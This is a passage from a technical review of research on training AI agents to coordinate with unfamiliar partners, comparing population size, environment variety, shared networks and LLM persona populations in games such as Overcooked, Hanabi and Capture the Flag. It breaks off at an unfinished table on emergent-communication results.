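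PopGen and the quality-diversity search probably had such different results in large part because their training partners differed in how closely they resembled the test partners. PopGen's training and test partners both had roles that a person might recognise. The quality-diversity search spread its partners across combinations of subtask counts, many of which may not resemble anything the agent met in testing. This explanation is still a guess, because neither study varied resemblance while keeping competence fixed.

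### Partners an agent can learn to tell apart

Even if every partner is competent and relevant, the final agent might not learn to adapt to them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for guessing the number and loses one for guessing wrong. Either player can end the round with no points, and Bob sees the right answer afterwards. Each Alice has her own code, such as signal A for 1 and B for 2.

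Bob doesn't need to practise with all 24 codes that use every signal once. He can decline to guess the first three times he sees a new signal, note the right answers, and work out the fourth by elimination. This scores about 13 points out of 16 on average, even with a code he has never seen. A few partners could in principle be enough to teach him this procedure. But with so few, he could instead memorise their codes, which wouldn't help with a new one.

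Ni and colleagues found that a larger pool of training partners made it harder for a single agent to adapt. The agent settled on one fixed way of playing that did tolerably with many of them. Their alternative method sorts the partners into groups by how well they play together and trains a separate agent for each group. During a game, it predicts what the new partner intends to do and switches to the agent for the most similar group. With a large pool, this method did better than the single agent.

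The agent trained with the quality-diversity population may have failed for the same reason, since changing its partner did not hurt its performance. It trained for 50 million steps, which is 1.4 million per partner if it had 36 partners, but only 50,000 per team if it trained with a team from each of the 1,000 cells. A longer run with the same population would help show whether the partners were bad or the agent needed more practice. The agent might also need a different training method, because an agent can get stuck on a fixed way of playing no matter how long it trains.

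Grouping partners also gives a better idea of how many different conventions a population contains. In one Overcooked kitchen, Ni and colleagues' method sorted ten partners into three groups. Averaged over seven kitchens, results were similar with two to five groups.

But a few partners weren't enough in Counter Circuit, the hardest kitchen Ni and colleagues tested. When they increased the pool from 5 partners to 75, scores with 25 unfamiliar partners rose for both methods, but more for the one that grouped its partners. Producing 75 partners takes 15 times as many training runs as producing 5, so the extra partners are more worthwhile if the final agent can learn to tell them apart.

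## The case for varying the environment instead of the agents

Partners trained in one Overcooked kitchen are of little use in another, so preparing an agent for 20 kitchens could mean training 20 populations. The alternative is to train one agent by self-play and keep changing the kitchen. An agent that always works in the same kitchen can get by with a fixed routine, such as taking an onion from the third cell from the left and carrying it clockwise, but that routine fails if the onions move. An agent that has to cook in many different kitchens must learn what onions and pots are for, and how to keep out of its partner's way. If agents from separate training runs all learn much the same general rules, they should be able to work together without anyone having to train a population.

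Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, call this approach Cross-Environment Cooperation. If S(a, b, m) is the average score of agents a and b in environment m, the two approaches maximise different averages:

- Population methods: the average of S(agent, partner, m) over many partners, with m fixed
- Cross-Environment Cooperation: the average of S(agent, agent, m) over many environments

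### A toy task with two conventions

Jha and colleagues first compared varying the environment with varying the agents on a small grid. Two agents start on opposite sides, and both earn points while they stand on different goal squares. Both goals are equally far away, so agents from separate self-play runs can learn opposite conventions (red up and blue down, or the reverse) and fail when paired.

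Fictitious Co-Play did better with new partners on this grid, but failed when the starts and goals moved. The cross-environment agent trained only on other arrangements of the grid, but with unfamiliar partners it scored 0.931 of the maximum on the original, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. It used no more compute than the plain self-play agent. Random positions probably help because one agent is usually closer to one of the goals, and agents from separate runs are likely to learn that each should take the nearer goal.

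The advantage shrank when there were more conventions to choose from. In a second version, the agents could meet the goal on either a green pair of squares or a pink pair, which gives four good strategies instead of two. The cross-environment agent's score with new partners fell to 0.404 on the original arrangement and 0.446 on new ones. This is a drop of more than half, though Jha and colleagues call it slight. The agent still beat Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 0.251 and 0.005.

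### Generated kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else, and places onions, plates, a pot and a serving point where an agent can reach them. It then adds a second set, picks starting positions, and rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. The generator runs on the same chip as the training, so making new kitchens adds almost no time to training.

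They trained six agents per method and tested them with partners from other runs. The cross-environment agents averaged 131 points on the five standard kitchens, which the generator excluded. They outscored agents trained in those kitchens by Fictitious Co-Play or by E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random. On 100 new kitchens, the single-kitchen agents scored nothing. Training a cross-environment agent for another 100 million steps in one standard kitchen raised its score there but lowered it in new kitchens.

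Eighty people then played with the agents in one of two standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play's agents. They scored lower than E3T's agents. People still preferred them to E3T's agents and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a poor player's plan may score lower than one that ignores it.

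The test kitchens may not have been very new, because they had the same walls as the training kitchens. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) criticise this in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* and generate whole kitchens from scratch instead. None of the methods they tried generalised well to both new kitchens and new partners. Jha and colleagues object that this generator can produce kitchens in which nobody can make soup, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge. Either the familiarity of the walls or the quality of the training kitchens could explain the different results, since the two studies differ in both.

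### A re-run with a different ranking

Jha and colleagues trained every model for 3 billion steps. The single-kitchen methods needed a separate model for each kitchen, so covering all five took at least 15 billion steps, compared with 3 billion for one cross-environment agent. A single kitchen may need far fewer than 3 billion steps, though, so this comparison may overstate the advantage of varying the environment.

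Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, repeated the comparison but trained the competing methods for much less time. According to their listed settings, Fictitious Co-Play trained ten partners and a final agent for 30 million steps each, or 1.65 billion steps over the five kitchens. Its agents averaged 224 points with partners from other runs, while the cross-environment agents averaged 156 after 3 billion steps and did better in only one kitchen.

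This is good evidence against the original ranking, although Kang and colleagues were promoting a method of their own. The cross-environment agents may have needed more training. In one kitchen they scored 82 when paired with copies of themselves, about half the score of ordinary self-play agents. Jha and colleagues found that scores were still rising when they stopped training at 3 billion steps.

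The better choice therefore depends on the number of kitchens. In Kang and colleagues' tests, cross-environment training took 44 hours, while Fictitious Co-Play averaged 3 hours and 12 minutes per kitchen. At those speeds, training one agent across environments is faster for 14 or more kitchens.

### Unfamiliar situations

One possible explanation for why training in new kitchens helps an agent deal with new partners is that many failures with new partners have little to do with conventions. For example, an unfamiliar partner might leave a plate on an unusual counter, and an agent that has never seen a plate there may stop working.

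*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb, so the players don't need a convention. But self-play agents fail with partners they didn't train with, because each Bob has only seen the bulbs that his own Alice uses. A Bob trained with an Alice that presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice.

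Gessler and colleagues tested this in Overcooked by training ten agents with self-play and regularly pairing them up to record the situations that arose. The agents then started their self-play episodes from those situations, with no increase in total training steps. The table shows the three standard kitchens where ordinary self-play agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | With other agents | Varied starts: with a copy | With other agents |
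|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Scores with other agents rose sharply even though no agent had trained with another. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain much of why agents score poorly together, and training in generated kitchens is another way to expose agents to such situations. The experiment needed a population to supply the starting situations, so it doesn't show that a single agent would have found them.

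Varied starts helped much less when the agents had to communicate. Gessler and colleagues built six new kitchens in which some agents can't see the recipe and have to learn it from their partner. One agent might put an onion on the middle counter as a signal, but another agent may not know what it means. With varied starts, agents averaged 164 points with their own copies and only 12 with other agents. Fictitious Co-Play, which uses a small population, averaged 16 with other agents.

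### Conventions that work everywhere

Varying the environment removes conventions that depend on one layout, but not conventions that work in every layout. Suppose two agents must meet at one of two goals, and the goals move each episode. One run might learn to go to the goal furthest left, and another to the one nearest the top. Both rules work perfectly in self-play, wherever the goals are. But if the goals' horizontal and vertical positions are independent, agents from the two runs pick the same goal only half the time. Training on more layouts wouldn't help, because neither run's agents would have a reason to change their rule.

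*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in a foraging task of the same kind, where two agents must reach the same goal and stay there. The cross-environment agent did well in new environments with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with a new partner. When both the environment and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with a population of partners across many environments.

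Separate runs also differed in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues put eight cross-environment agents in the same situation, holding an onion in the corner of a ring-shaped kitchen. Some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, the kind of disagreement that leads to collisions. Across the five standard kitchens, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' actions averaged 0.299, compared with 0.309 for partners trained in each kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play, so there is no sign that varied environments made separate runs converge on one strategy.

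### Combining both kinds of variety

If varying the environment leaves conventions in place, it makes sense to vary the partners too. Jha and colleagues tried this by combining their method with E3T, so that half of the partner's behaviour was random. The combined method averaged only 28 points on the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for the original method. On 100 new kitchens it scored 58, while agents given extra training in one standard kitchen scored 42. Beating those agents is weak evidence for the combined method, because the extra training had made them worse in new kitchens.

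During training, the combined method earned about half as much reward as the original in the same number of steps. Jha and colleagues think it needed longer training and a larger network, because the agent had to cope with noisy partners and changing kitchens at once. The partners may also have been the wrong kind, since a partner that acts at random half the time doesn't teach the agent about other sensible conventions.

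An earlier system, described in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), used more competent partners. The researchers generated 6,000 kitchens, checked that each was solvable, and trained an agent with up to eight of its own checkpoints. Training favoured combinations of partner and kitchen in which the agent scored poorly. In tests with 20 people, the agent did better in four of five new kitchens than one trained by self-play on random kitchens. Checkpoints require no extra training runs, but the researchers acknowledge that past versions of one agent don't provide very diverse strategies.

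Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, uses separately trained partners. It has two stages:

1. Train six partners by self-play across generated kitchens, each from a different random start, and save early, middle and late checkpoints.
2. Freeze the partners and train a final agent with them, changing both the partner and the kitchen.

The final agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next action. That depends partly on what its partner does, so the task encourages the agent to keep track of its partner. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar partners. The rest of the network was the same size as the one Jha and colleagues used, so combining the two kinds of variety didn't require a larger network.

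The finished agent seemed to adapt to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, leaving the partner to add another. With a less trained partner, it tended to carry the onion to a different pot that needed only one more.

Cross-Environment Co-Play scored higher than the environment-only method on both the standard kitchens and 100 new ones. It also did best in a study where 73 people each played one game with each of six agents. They rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. But the study did not include E3T, which had scored higher than the environment-only agents in the earlier study with people.

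### What the combination cost

The six partners and the final agent each trained for 3 billion steps, for a total of 21 billion, seven times as many as one environment-only agent. If all the partners train in parallel, the elapsed time only doubles, from about one day to two.

The comparison with single-kitchen methods depends on how many kitchens the agent must handle. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many steps they trained those methods for, but the table shows how many steps each approach would use in total if every agent trained for 3 billion.

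| Approach | Steps for one kitchen | Steps for five kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, one kitchen at a time | 3 billion | 15 billion |
| Self-play across kitchens | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Six partners and a final agent, one kitchen at a time | 21 billion | 105 billion |
| Six partners and a final agent, across kitchens | 21 billion | 21 billion |

If each agent trained for the same number of steps, combining both kinds of variety would take fewer steps than training a new population for each of five kitchens. But if 30 million steps per agent are enough in a single kitchen, as they were in Kang and colleagues' tests, training seven agents for each of five kitchens would take only about 1 billion steps.

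The missing comparison is with one environment-only agent trained for all 21 billion steps. The extra training might close some of the gap in Overcooked, where the agent's scores were still rising at 3 billion steps. In the foraging task, longer self-play would probably just strengthen each run's own rule for choosing a goal.

Kang and colleagues' method suggests that partners can have different conventions without each needing a separate network. They train one network to play many partners by giving it certain situations to avoid as input and penalising it for entering them. A partner that must avoid its usual route, for example, has to find another. The final agent trains alongside this network, and the two share 30 million steps per kitchen. The final agent averaged 279 points on the standard kitchens with partners from other runs, compared with 224 for Fictitious Co-Play, although Kang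 and colleagues tuned their method separately for each kitchen.

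## The case that extra agents can be made cheap

The budget formula, which multiplies the number of agents by the steps each one trains for, holds only if every agent learns alone. Partners that train separately in Overcooked, for example, each have to learn the same basics. If they could share what they learn, adding an agent would take much less training away from the others. PopGen avoids training partners by using short programs instead. Other methods put many agents in one network, train many networks on one chip, or create an agent by giving a language model a new prompt. The risk is that agents made in these ways are also more alike.

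### One network for a whole population

PSRO usually trains each new agent from scratch, and the researcher has to decide when to stop and start the next one. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the whole population in a single network. The network receives the player's observations and a list of weights that specifies which members of the population to train against. In rock-paper-scissors, if all the weight is on the rock player, the network learns to play paper. All the policies share the layers that process observations and keep a memory of them, and only the last layers use the list.

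All the policies keep training at once, so none stops too early. In seven PSRO passes of 100,000 gradient steps each, every new agent learns from 100,000 steps, while the common layers of a shared network learn from all 700,000.

Liu and colleagues tested this on running-with-scissors, a game in which two players collect rocks, papers and scissors, then compare what they hold. Each player sees only a small area in front of them. The shared population of eight policies beat PSRO's populations of eight after the same total number of gradient steps, and also beat versions of PSRO that took twice as many. Starting each PSRO agent from the previous one didn't make PSRO's populations any harder to beat, so the shared population's advantage didn't come only from not having to relearn basic skills.

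Another experiment suggests that the shared layers help new agents find winning strategies. Liu and colleagues trained new agents to beat fixed mixtures of the population's policies. Against a mixture of the first two policies, an agent trained from scratch learned to win, but slowly. Against mixtures of the first four or seven, it failed even after long training, while agents that inherited the shared layers learned to win. Those layers came from an earlier stage of the run that produced the opponents, so some of the benefit may come from experience with similar opponents.

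The method has drawbacks. About 30% of games go to estimating the payoff table, and these games don't improve the policies. Raising the maximum number of policies also doesn't guarantee more of them, because the network starts training a new policy only when the previous one has a share of the equilibrium. In running-with-scissors, the number levelled off at 12 however high Liu and colleagues set the maximum, and populations larger than eight were only slightly harder to exploit than populations of eight. The game may not reward more than about 12 strategies, or training may have been unable to find more, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues lean towards.

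A shared network can also produce policies that nobody trained individually. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) trains the network against random mixtures of its own policies as well as the mixtures PSRO would choose. In a small card game, the network played close to the exact best response to any mixture when it was given that mixture's weights. Without them, it did markedly worse at first but could infer which opponent it faced as the game went on.

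### Many small output modules

Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, apply the idea to cooperative partners. Their method, ScaPT, gives all the partners one common network that processes observations and memory, followed by a small output module for each partner. If the common part has S parameters and a module has M, then K partners need

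S + K × M parameters, instead of K × (S + M)

The shared part of the network includes two memory layers of width 512, which together have about 4.2 million parameters. Each partner's module has two layers, and if these are also 512 wide, a module for two-player Hanabi has about 0.27 million parameters. Eight partners then need about 6.4 million parameters, excluding the input layer, compared with about 36 million for eight separate networks.

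The main saving comes from the replay buffer, the store of past games from which an agent learns. ScaPT's partners share one buffer, whereas in the usual design each partner has its own. The parameters take up less memory than the buffers do. Even with the extra copies that training requires, 36 million parameters take up less than 1 GB.

Sharing this much can make the partners identical, so ScaPT adds a term to make them differ. When one module takes an action, training lowers the value that the other modules assign to that action in the same situation. Hui and colleagues tested the term in Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Without the term, the probability that two partners would choose the same action quickly rose to 1, so the population effectively had only one member. With a moderate weight on the term, the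 partners stayed different. A weight ten times larger did not make them more varied, and it made them worse at playing with copies of themselves.

In a simpler game, one player picks a row of a 50-by-50 table while the other picks a column, and 50 of the 2,500 combinations earn the full reward. The number of partners might matter here because, if each partner settles on one winning combination, two partners can cover at most two of the 50. With populations of two, every method did well in self-play and badly in cross-play. Extra partners helped only if the method kept them different. ScaPT's cross-play scores rose markedly as Hui and colleagues added partners, up to 30, while the other population methods didn't benefit.

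### Hanabi on a fixed memory budget

Hui and colleagues then limited each method to 128 GB of RAM and 48 GB of GPU memory in five-player Hanabi. Trajectory diversity and the maximum-entropy method could each fit only one partner, so they had no population to diversify. Their final agents scored 4.2 and 6.7 out of 25 when paired with 40 agents trained by ordinary self-play methods. ScaPT could fit eight partners, and its final agent scored 11.4.

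Most of that gap came from the number of partners. When Hui and colleagues gave the other two methods the same shared network, they scored almost as well:

| Partners | Trajectory diversity | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

All three methods did better with five partners than with two, but worse with 15 than with eight. Each result is an average of only four runs, so the small differences mean little, though a drop in all three methods is harder to dismiss. Hui and colleagues suggest that each method has its own best population size.

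A simpler explanation is the old trade-off between the number of partners and how much training each one gets. According to the listed settings, every model trained for 500 epochs with a replay buffer of the same size. If the partners share the games equally, each of 15 partners gets a third as much experience as each of five. The common layers still learn from every game, but each partner's module, the only part that makes it different from the others, learns only from that partner's games. Training the population of 15 for three times as long would test this.

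### Many networks on one chip

The agents can instead keep separate networks and share only the hardware. Flajolet and colleagues stack the networks of a whole population so that one instruction to the chip updates all of them. The agents stay as different as they would be on separate machines.

Updating more than 15 agents together was at least four times as fast as updating them one after another with standard code, on all but one of the chips tested. Part of the gain came from compiling the code in advance, which also speeds up a single agent. With a fourfold speed-up, 20 agents still take five times as long as one agent run with standard code. Once the chip was fully busy, each extra agent added its full share of time.

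To tune hyperparameters, Flajolet and colleagues trained 80 agents on four T4s, a cheap type of GPU, with 20 on each. After any given amount of time, the best of the 80 usually did at least as well as the best of 80 separate runs that each had a T4 to itself.

The processor cores that ran the simulators cost more than the GPUs. At the listed average cloud prices, the 40 cores cost $2.48 an hour and the four T4 GPUs cost $1.36. The simulators were fast, taking about a thousandth of a second per step, and up to 30 cores were enough to keep 80 agents supplied. A simulator that took 20 times as long per step would need up to 600 cores, which would cost about $37 an hour. Researchers can avoid this by running the simulator on the GPU too, as Jha and colleagues did with their generated kitchens, but someone has to write a version of the game that runs there.

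Stacking also works only if all the agents have the same architecture. In Flajolet and colleagues' experiments, each agent trained in its own copy of the environment and never interacted with the others. When agents play one another, at least two networks must act at every step.

### A new agent from a new prompt

A sentence of instructions can make a language model a cautious negotiator or a reckless one. A researcher could therefore create a thousand agents in an afternoon without training any, which would reduce N × T to zero. But each move these agents make requires running a large network, so training a final agent against them could take more compute than training small opponents from scratch.

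A thousand of them would also probably be too similar to count as a thousand in any useful sense. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

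These figures are high partly because the measure also gives high scores to answers that express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, about 61% were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models repeat themselves, but less than the raw similarities suggest.

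Counting ideas directly still gives a low number. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People might give the same answer, since the metaphor is ancient, and neither study includes human answers for comparison.

Their test of a persona is more worrying for anyone who hopes to create agents by prompting. Telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery raised the number of dimensions their answers occupied in embedding space from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Many of the poetic answers were hard to classify, so the count may miss some new ideas. But a researcher who measured only the embeddings would have concluded that the persona made the population much more diverse.

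### Wrong in the same way

If agents make the same mistakes, a learner can't discover those mistakes by playing against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and calculated the average correlation φ between the models' errors. The effective number of independent models is then

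effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.2. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so a hundred models would be worth hardly more than nine. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because a third of the questions were the ones people disagreed on most. People's errors were correlated too, though less, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. Other tests also find shared errors among models, however. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in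 Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they have the same developer or architecture, or if both are more accurate. More accurate models may therefore make less varied populations.

All of this evidence comes from question answering, and the effective number of models in a vote isn't quite the right measure for a training population. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A lone correct model gets outvoted, but a single opponent that punishes a mistake can teach an agent to stop making it, if the agent meets that opponent often enough. Some of the lone right answers were probably lucky guesses, so 98.4%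 overstates the variety.

### Copies, personas and different models

A team of different models can do better than a larger team of copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, built teams of 2 to 16 agents from three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They tested the teams on seven sets of questions and compared teams that made the same number of model calls. The table shows the results when the agents voted. The last column is an effective number of agents, calculated from how similar their written reasoning was on one set of science questions.

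| Team | Agents needed to match 16 copies | Best accuracy at any team size | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16 | 65.5% | 1.20 |
| Copies with different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 1.35 |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% | 1.25 |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 1.52 |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona matched 16 copies with an eighth of the calls. Personas alone made the reasoning look more varied than different models did, but barely raised the best accuracy. As with the poet, a prompt changes how an answer reads more than whether it is correct.

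The comparison is somewhat biased toward the mixed teams. The figures for copies are averages over the three models, so a mixed team may win partly because it includes the strongest one. Kohli instead compared a panel with its best member, and the panel was no better on one set of questions and clearly worse on two. Copies are a poor choice either way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), five copies of one model were so nearly interchangeable that learning which one to consult brought little benefit.

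Fine-tuning each copy on different data should make the copies differ more than prompting does, because it changes their weights. But it also requires training, which prompting avoids. If eight copies divide 80,000 training examples, each learns from only 10,000. If each copy gets 80,000 of its own, the researcher needs eight times as much data and compute. The copies would still begin with the same gaps in their knowledge, and a short round of fine-tuning may not fill them.

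### Testing for shared blind spots

The main objection to building many agents from one shared network is that they also share its mistakes. If the common layers fail to represent some feature of the game, no output module can react to it, so every partner has the same blind spot. Likewise, if a language model never learned a fact, none of its personas will know it. The number of agents then overstates how many are distinct. Self-play left KataGo with this kind of weakness, and a shared network might spread one across a whole population.

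Checking whether ScaPT's partners act differently takes almost no extra compute, because one pass through the network gives every partner's choice in a situation. When Hui and colleagues removed the training term that pushes partners to differ, this check showed that the partners had collapsed into similar behavior. Cross-play, in which the partners are paired with one another, can then show whether their differences affect results.

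Neither test can detect something that all the agents lack. Hui and colleagues' Hanabi results include an example from off-belief learning, a method that uses no population and tries to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. In two-player games, its agents looked almost perfect in cross-play with agents from other runs of the same method, scoring 23.8 out of 25, but they scored only 3.8 with the 40 agents trained in other ways.

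Testing against outside agents matters even more for a population that shares one network, because its members don't come from separate training runs. A researcher could train a few agents separately, with a different method and a different network, and use them as a fixed panel for testing every population. Training the panel takes compute that the shared network was meant to save, but the researcher only has to train it once, however many agents it tests.

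## Comparing number with depth: what the experiments held fixed

Testing every population against the same panel makes the scores comparable, but the training must be comparable too, and in most experiments on population size it isn't. McKee and colleagues covered four very different games, and their results show what effects a larger population can have and why the cause of those effects is hard to identify.

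In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties and stop growing back once it is bare, so greedy players ruin the harvest for everyone. In Traffic Navigation, eight players gain a point for each goal they reach and lose one for each collision. The other two games are Overcooked and a grid version of Capture the Flag for two teams of two.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag, using one level (map) per run. They then mixed agents from populations of different sizes that had trained on the same level. The table gives average rewards, or Elo ratings for Capture the Flag, with expected action variation in brackets.

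| Agents | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 (0) | 56.8 (0) | 200 (0) | 751 (0) |
| 2 | 191 (0.20) | 55.7 (0.08) | 264 (0.15) | 936 (0.19) |
| 4 | 187 (0.36) | 57.5 (0.13) | 281 (0.36) | 1,042 (0.34) |
| 8 | 184 (0.49) | 58.8 (0.18) | 303 (0.54) | 1,123 (0.44) |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1,145 (0.48) |

Larger populations were more diverse by this measure in every game, though an average over pairs doesn't automatically rise with population size. McKee and colleagues suggest that random starting weights and separate exploration cause the diversity. But two agents have those as well, so the rise from two agents to eight needs further explanation.

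A population's diversity didn't predict how much it gained over lone agents. Populations of eight varied more in HarvestPatch than in Capture the Flag, but in HarvestPatch they earned no more than lone agents. In Capture the Flag, going from one agent to two added 185 rating points, which corresponds to winning 74% of games, while going from eight to sixteen added only 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53%. In Overcooked, populations of four and eight clearly beat lone agents, but the differences among populations of two, four and eight could be due to chance.

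McKee and colleagues found no effect of population size in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, but they could have missed one. Each population size had only five runs, and each run used a different level, which made the results vary more. A rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that eight agents could be about 20% better than one in either game, but not 52% better, as they were in Overcooked. Every population size was tested on the same levels, so comparing the sizes level by level would give a more precise estimate.

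### Ten thousand levels in the same number of steps

In the other half of the study, McKee and colleagues trained one agent at a time on 1 to 10,000 generated levels and tested it on 100 new ones. Each cell below gives the average reward on the training levels, then on the new levels.

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 / 97 | 66 / 6 | 360 / 0.4 | 214 / 3 |
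| 10 | 115 / 101 | 59 / 28 | 346 / 3 | 222 / 45 |
| 100 | 114 / 110 | 60 / 51 | 352 / 103 | 174 / 129 |
| 1,000 | 114 / 110 | 59 / 59 | 297 / 245 | 159 / 148 |
| 10,000 | 115 / 113 | 59 / 59 | 284 / 274 | 162 / 151 |

This half is a fair test of number against depth, but for levels rather than agents. The agent trained for the same total number of steps however many levels it had, so more levels meant less practice on each. In Overcooked, where each level is a kitchen, spreading 3 billion steps over 10,000 levels gives 300,000 steps per level, or about 560 episodes. The agent trained on 10,000 kitchens cooked almost as well in a new kitchen as in a familiar one, while the agent trained in a single kitchen was useless in any other.

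The shallower practice did lower ratings on a Capture the Flag level that all the agents had trained on, from a peak of 1,245 for agents with 100 training levels to 1,124 for those with 10,000. On new levels, ratings kept rising, from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000.

More varied training can also leave an agent worse off than its neighbours. In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents trained on one level and placed in a group trained on 10,000, and the lowest went to agents trained on 10,000 levels and placed in a group trained on one. This may be because the widely trained agents had learned restraint and the others took advantage of it.

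McKee and colleagues varied the number of agents only when training on one level, and the number of levels only when training one agent. So the study doesn't show whether a population would still help in Overcooked or Capture the Flag once the agents had trained on thousands of levels. They also found a way to increase diversity without adding agents. In HarvestPatch populations of four, giving each agent a different reward-sharing target raised expected action variation from 0.30 to 0.37. Giving all four the same target had no effect.

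### Sixteen agents and sixteen times the training

Unlike the comparison of levels, the comparison of population sizes is confounded by total compute. Every Capture the Flag agent trained for 3 billion steps, so the population of 16 used 48 billion steps in total and the lone agent used 3 billion. No lone agent trained for 48 billion steps, so the gain of 394 rating points could come from varied opponents, 16 times as much compute, or both.

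Depth may not have been quite constant either. The number of simulators rose in proportion to the population up to eight agents, but the population of 16 had no more simulators than the population of eight. If both trained for the same three days at the same simulator speed, each of the 16 agents had half as much new experience to learn from as each of the eight, which might partly explain why the gain from eight to 16 was small.

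McKee and colleagues trained agents until their rewards levelled off. In Overcooked, this is a reasonable argument that further training would have been wasted, because the reward measures what a pair achieves. Once it levels off, the agent has stopped getting better with its own copies. Lone agents already earned about 360 with copies on their training level, compared with 200 in the mixed pairings, so their problem was compatibility, which longer self-play often doesn't fix.

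The reply is much weaker for Capture the Flag, where an agent trained alone plays against copies of itself that improve at the same rate. An agent that gains 100 rating points every billion steps would still win half its games against itself. Its flag captures can also stay constant if its defence improves as fast as its attack. A flat reward in competitive self-play is therefore compatible with steady improvement, cycling through strategies, or no change at all.

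Even in a cooperative game, an agent's reward can stay level while its performance with other agents changes greatly. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) arranged 20 agents in a ring and trained each one to communicate about pictures with its two neighbours. With the usual training method, accuracy with all partners rose for about ten passes through the data. Accuracy with neighbours then stayed high while accuracy with more distant agents fell. With a different method, accuracy with neighbours was near 99% after about 20 passes, but accuracy with the most distant agents was still rising slowly after 150. Someone who watched only the training reward would have stopped too late with the usual method and too early with the other.

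### Populations that invent a language

Researchers who study how agents invent languages have varied population size more often than most. They have reason to expect an effect because larger human communities tend to have more regular languages, as *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes. In the usual experiment, a speaker sees an object and sends a string of arbitrary symbols, and a listener must identify the object from the symbols.

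In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) asked listeners to find the right picture among 1,024. They trained 1, 10 or 50 pairs and gave each agent the same average number of updates. They also compared the population of ten pairs with the best of ten pairs trained separately, which they chose on validation data. Training the ten separate pairs takes as much compute as training the population, and population studies usually lack this comparison. The table gives accuracy on new pictures from two collections.

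| | Faces (CelebA) | Objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
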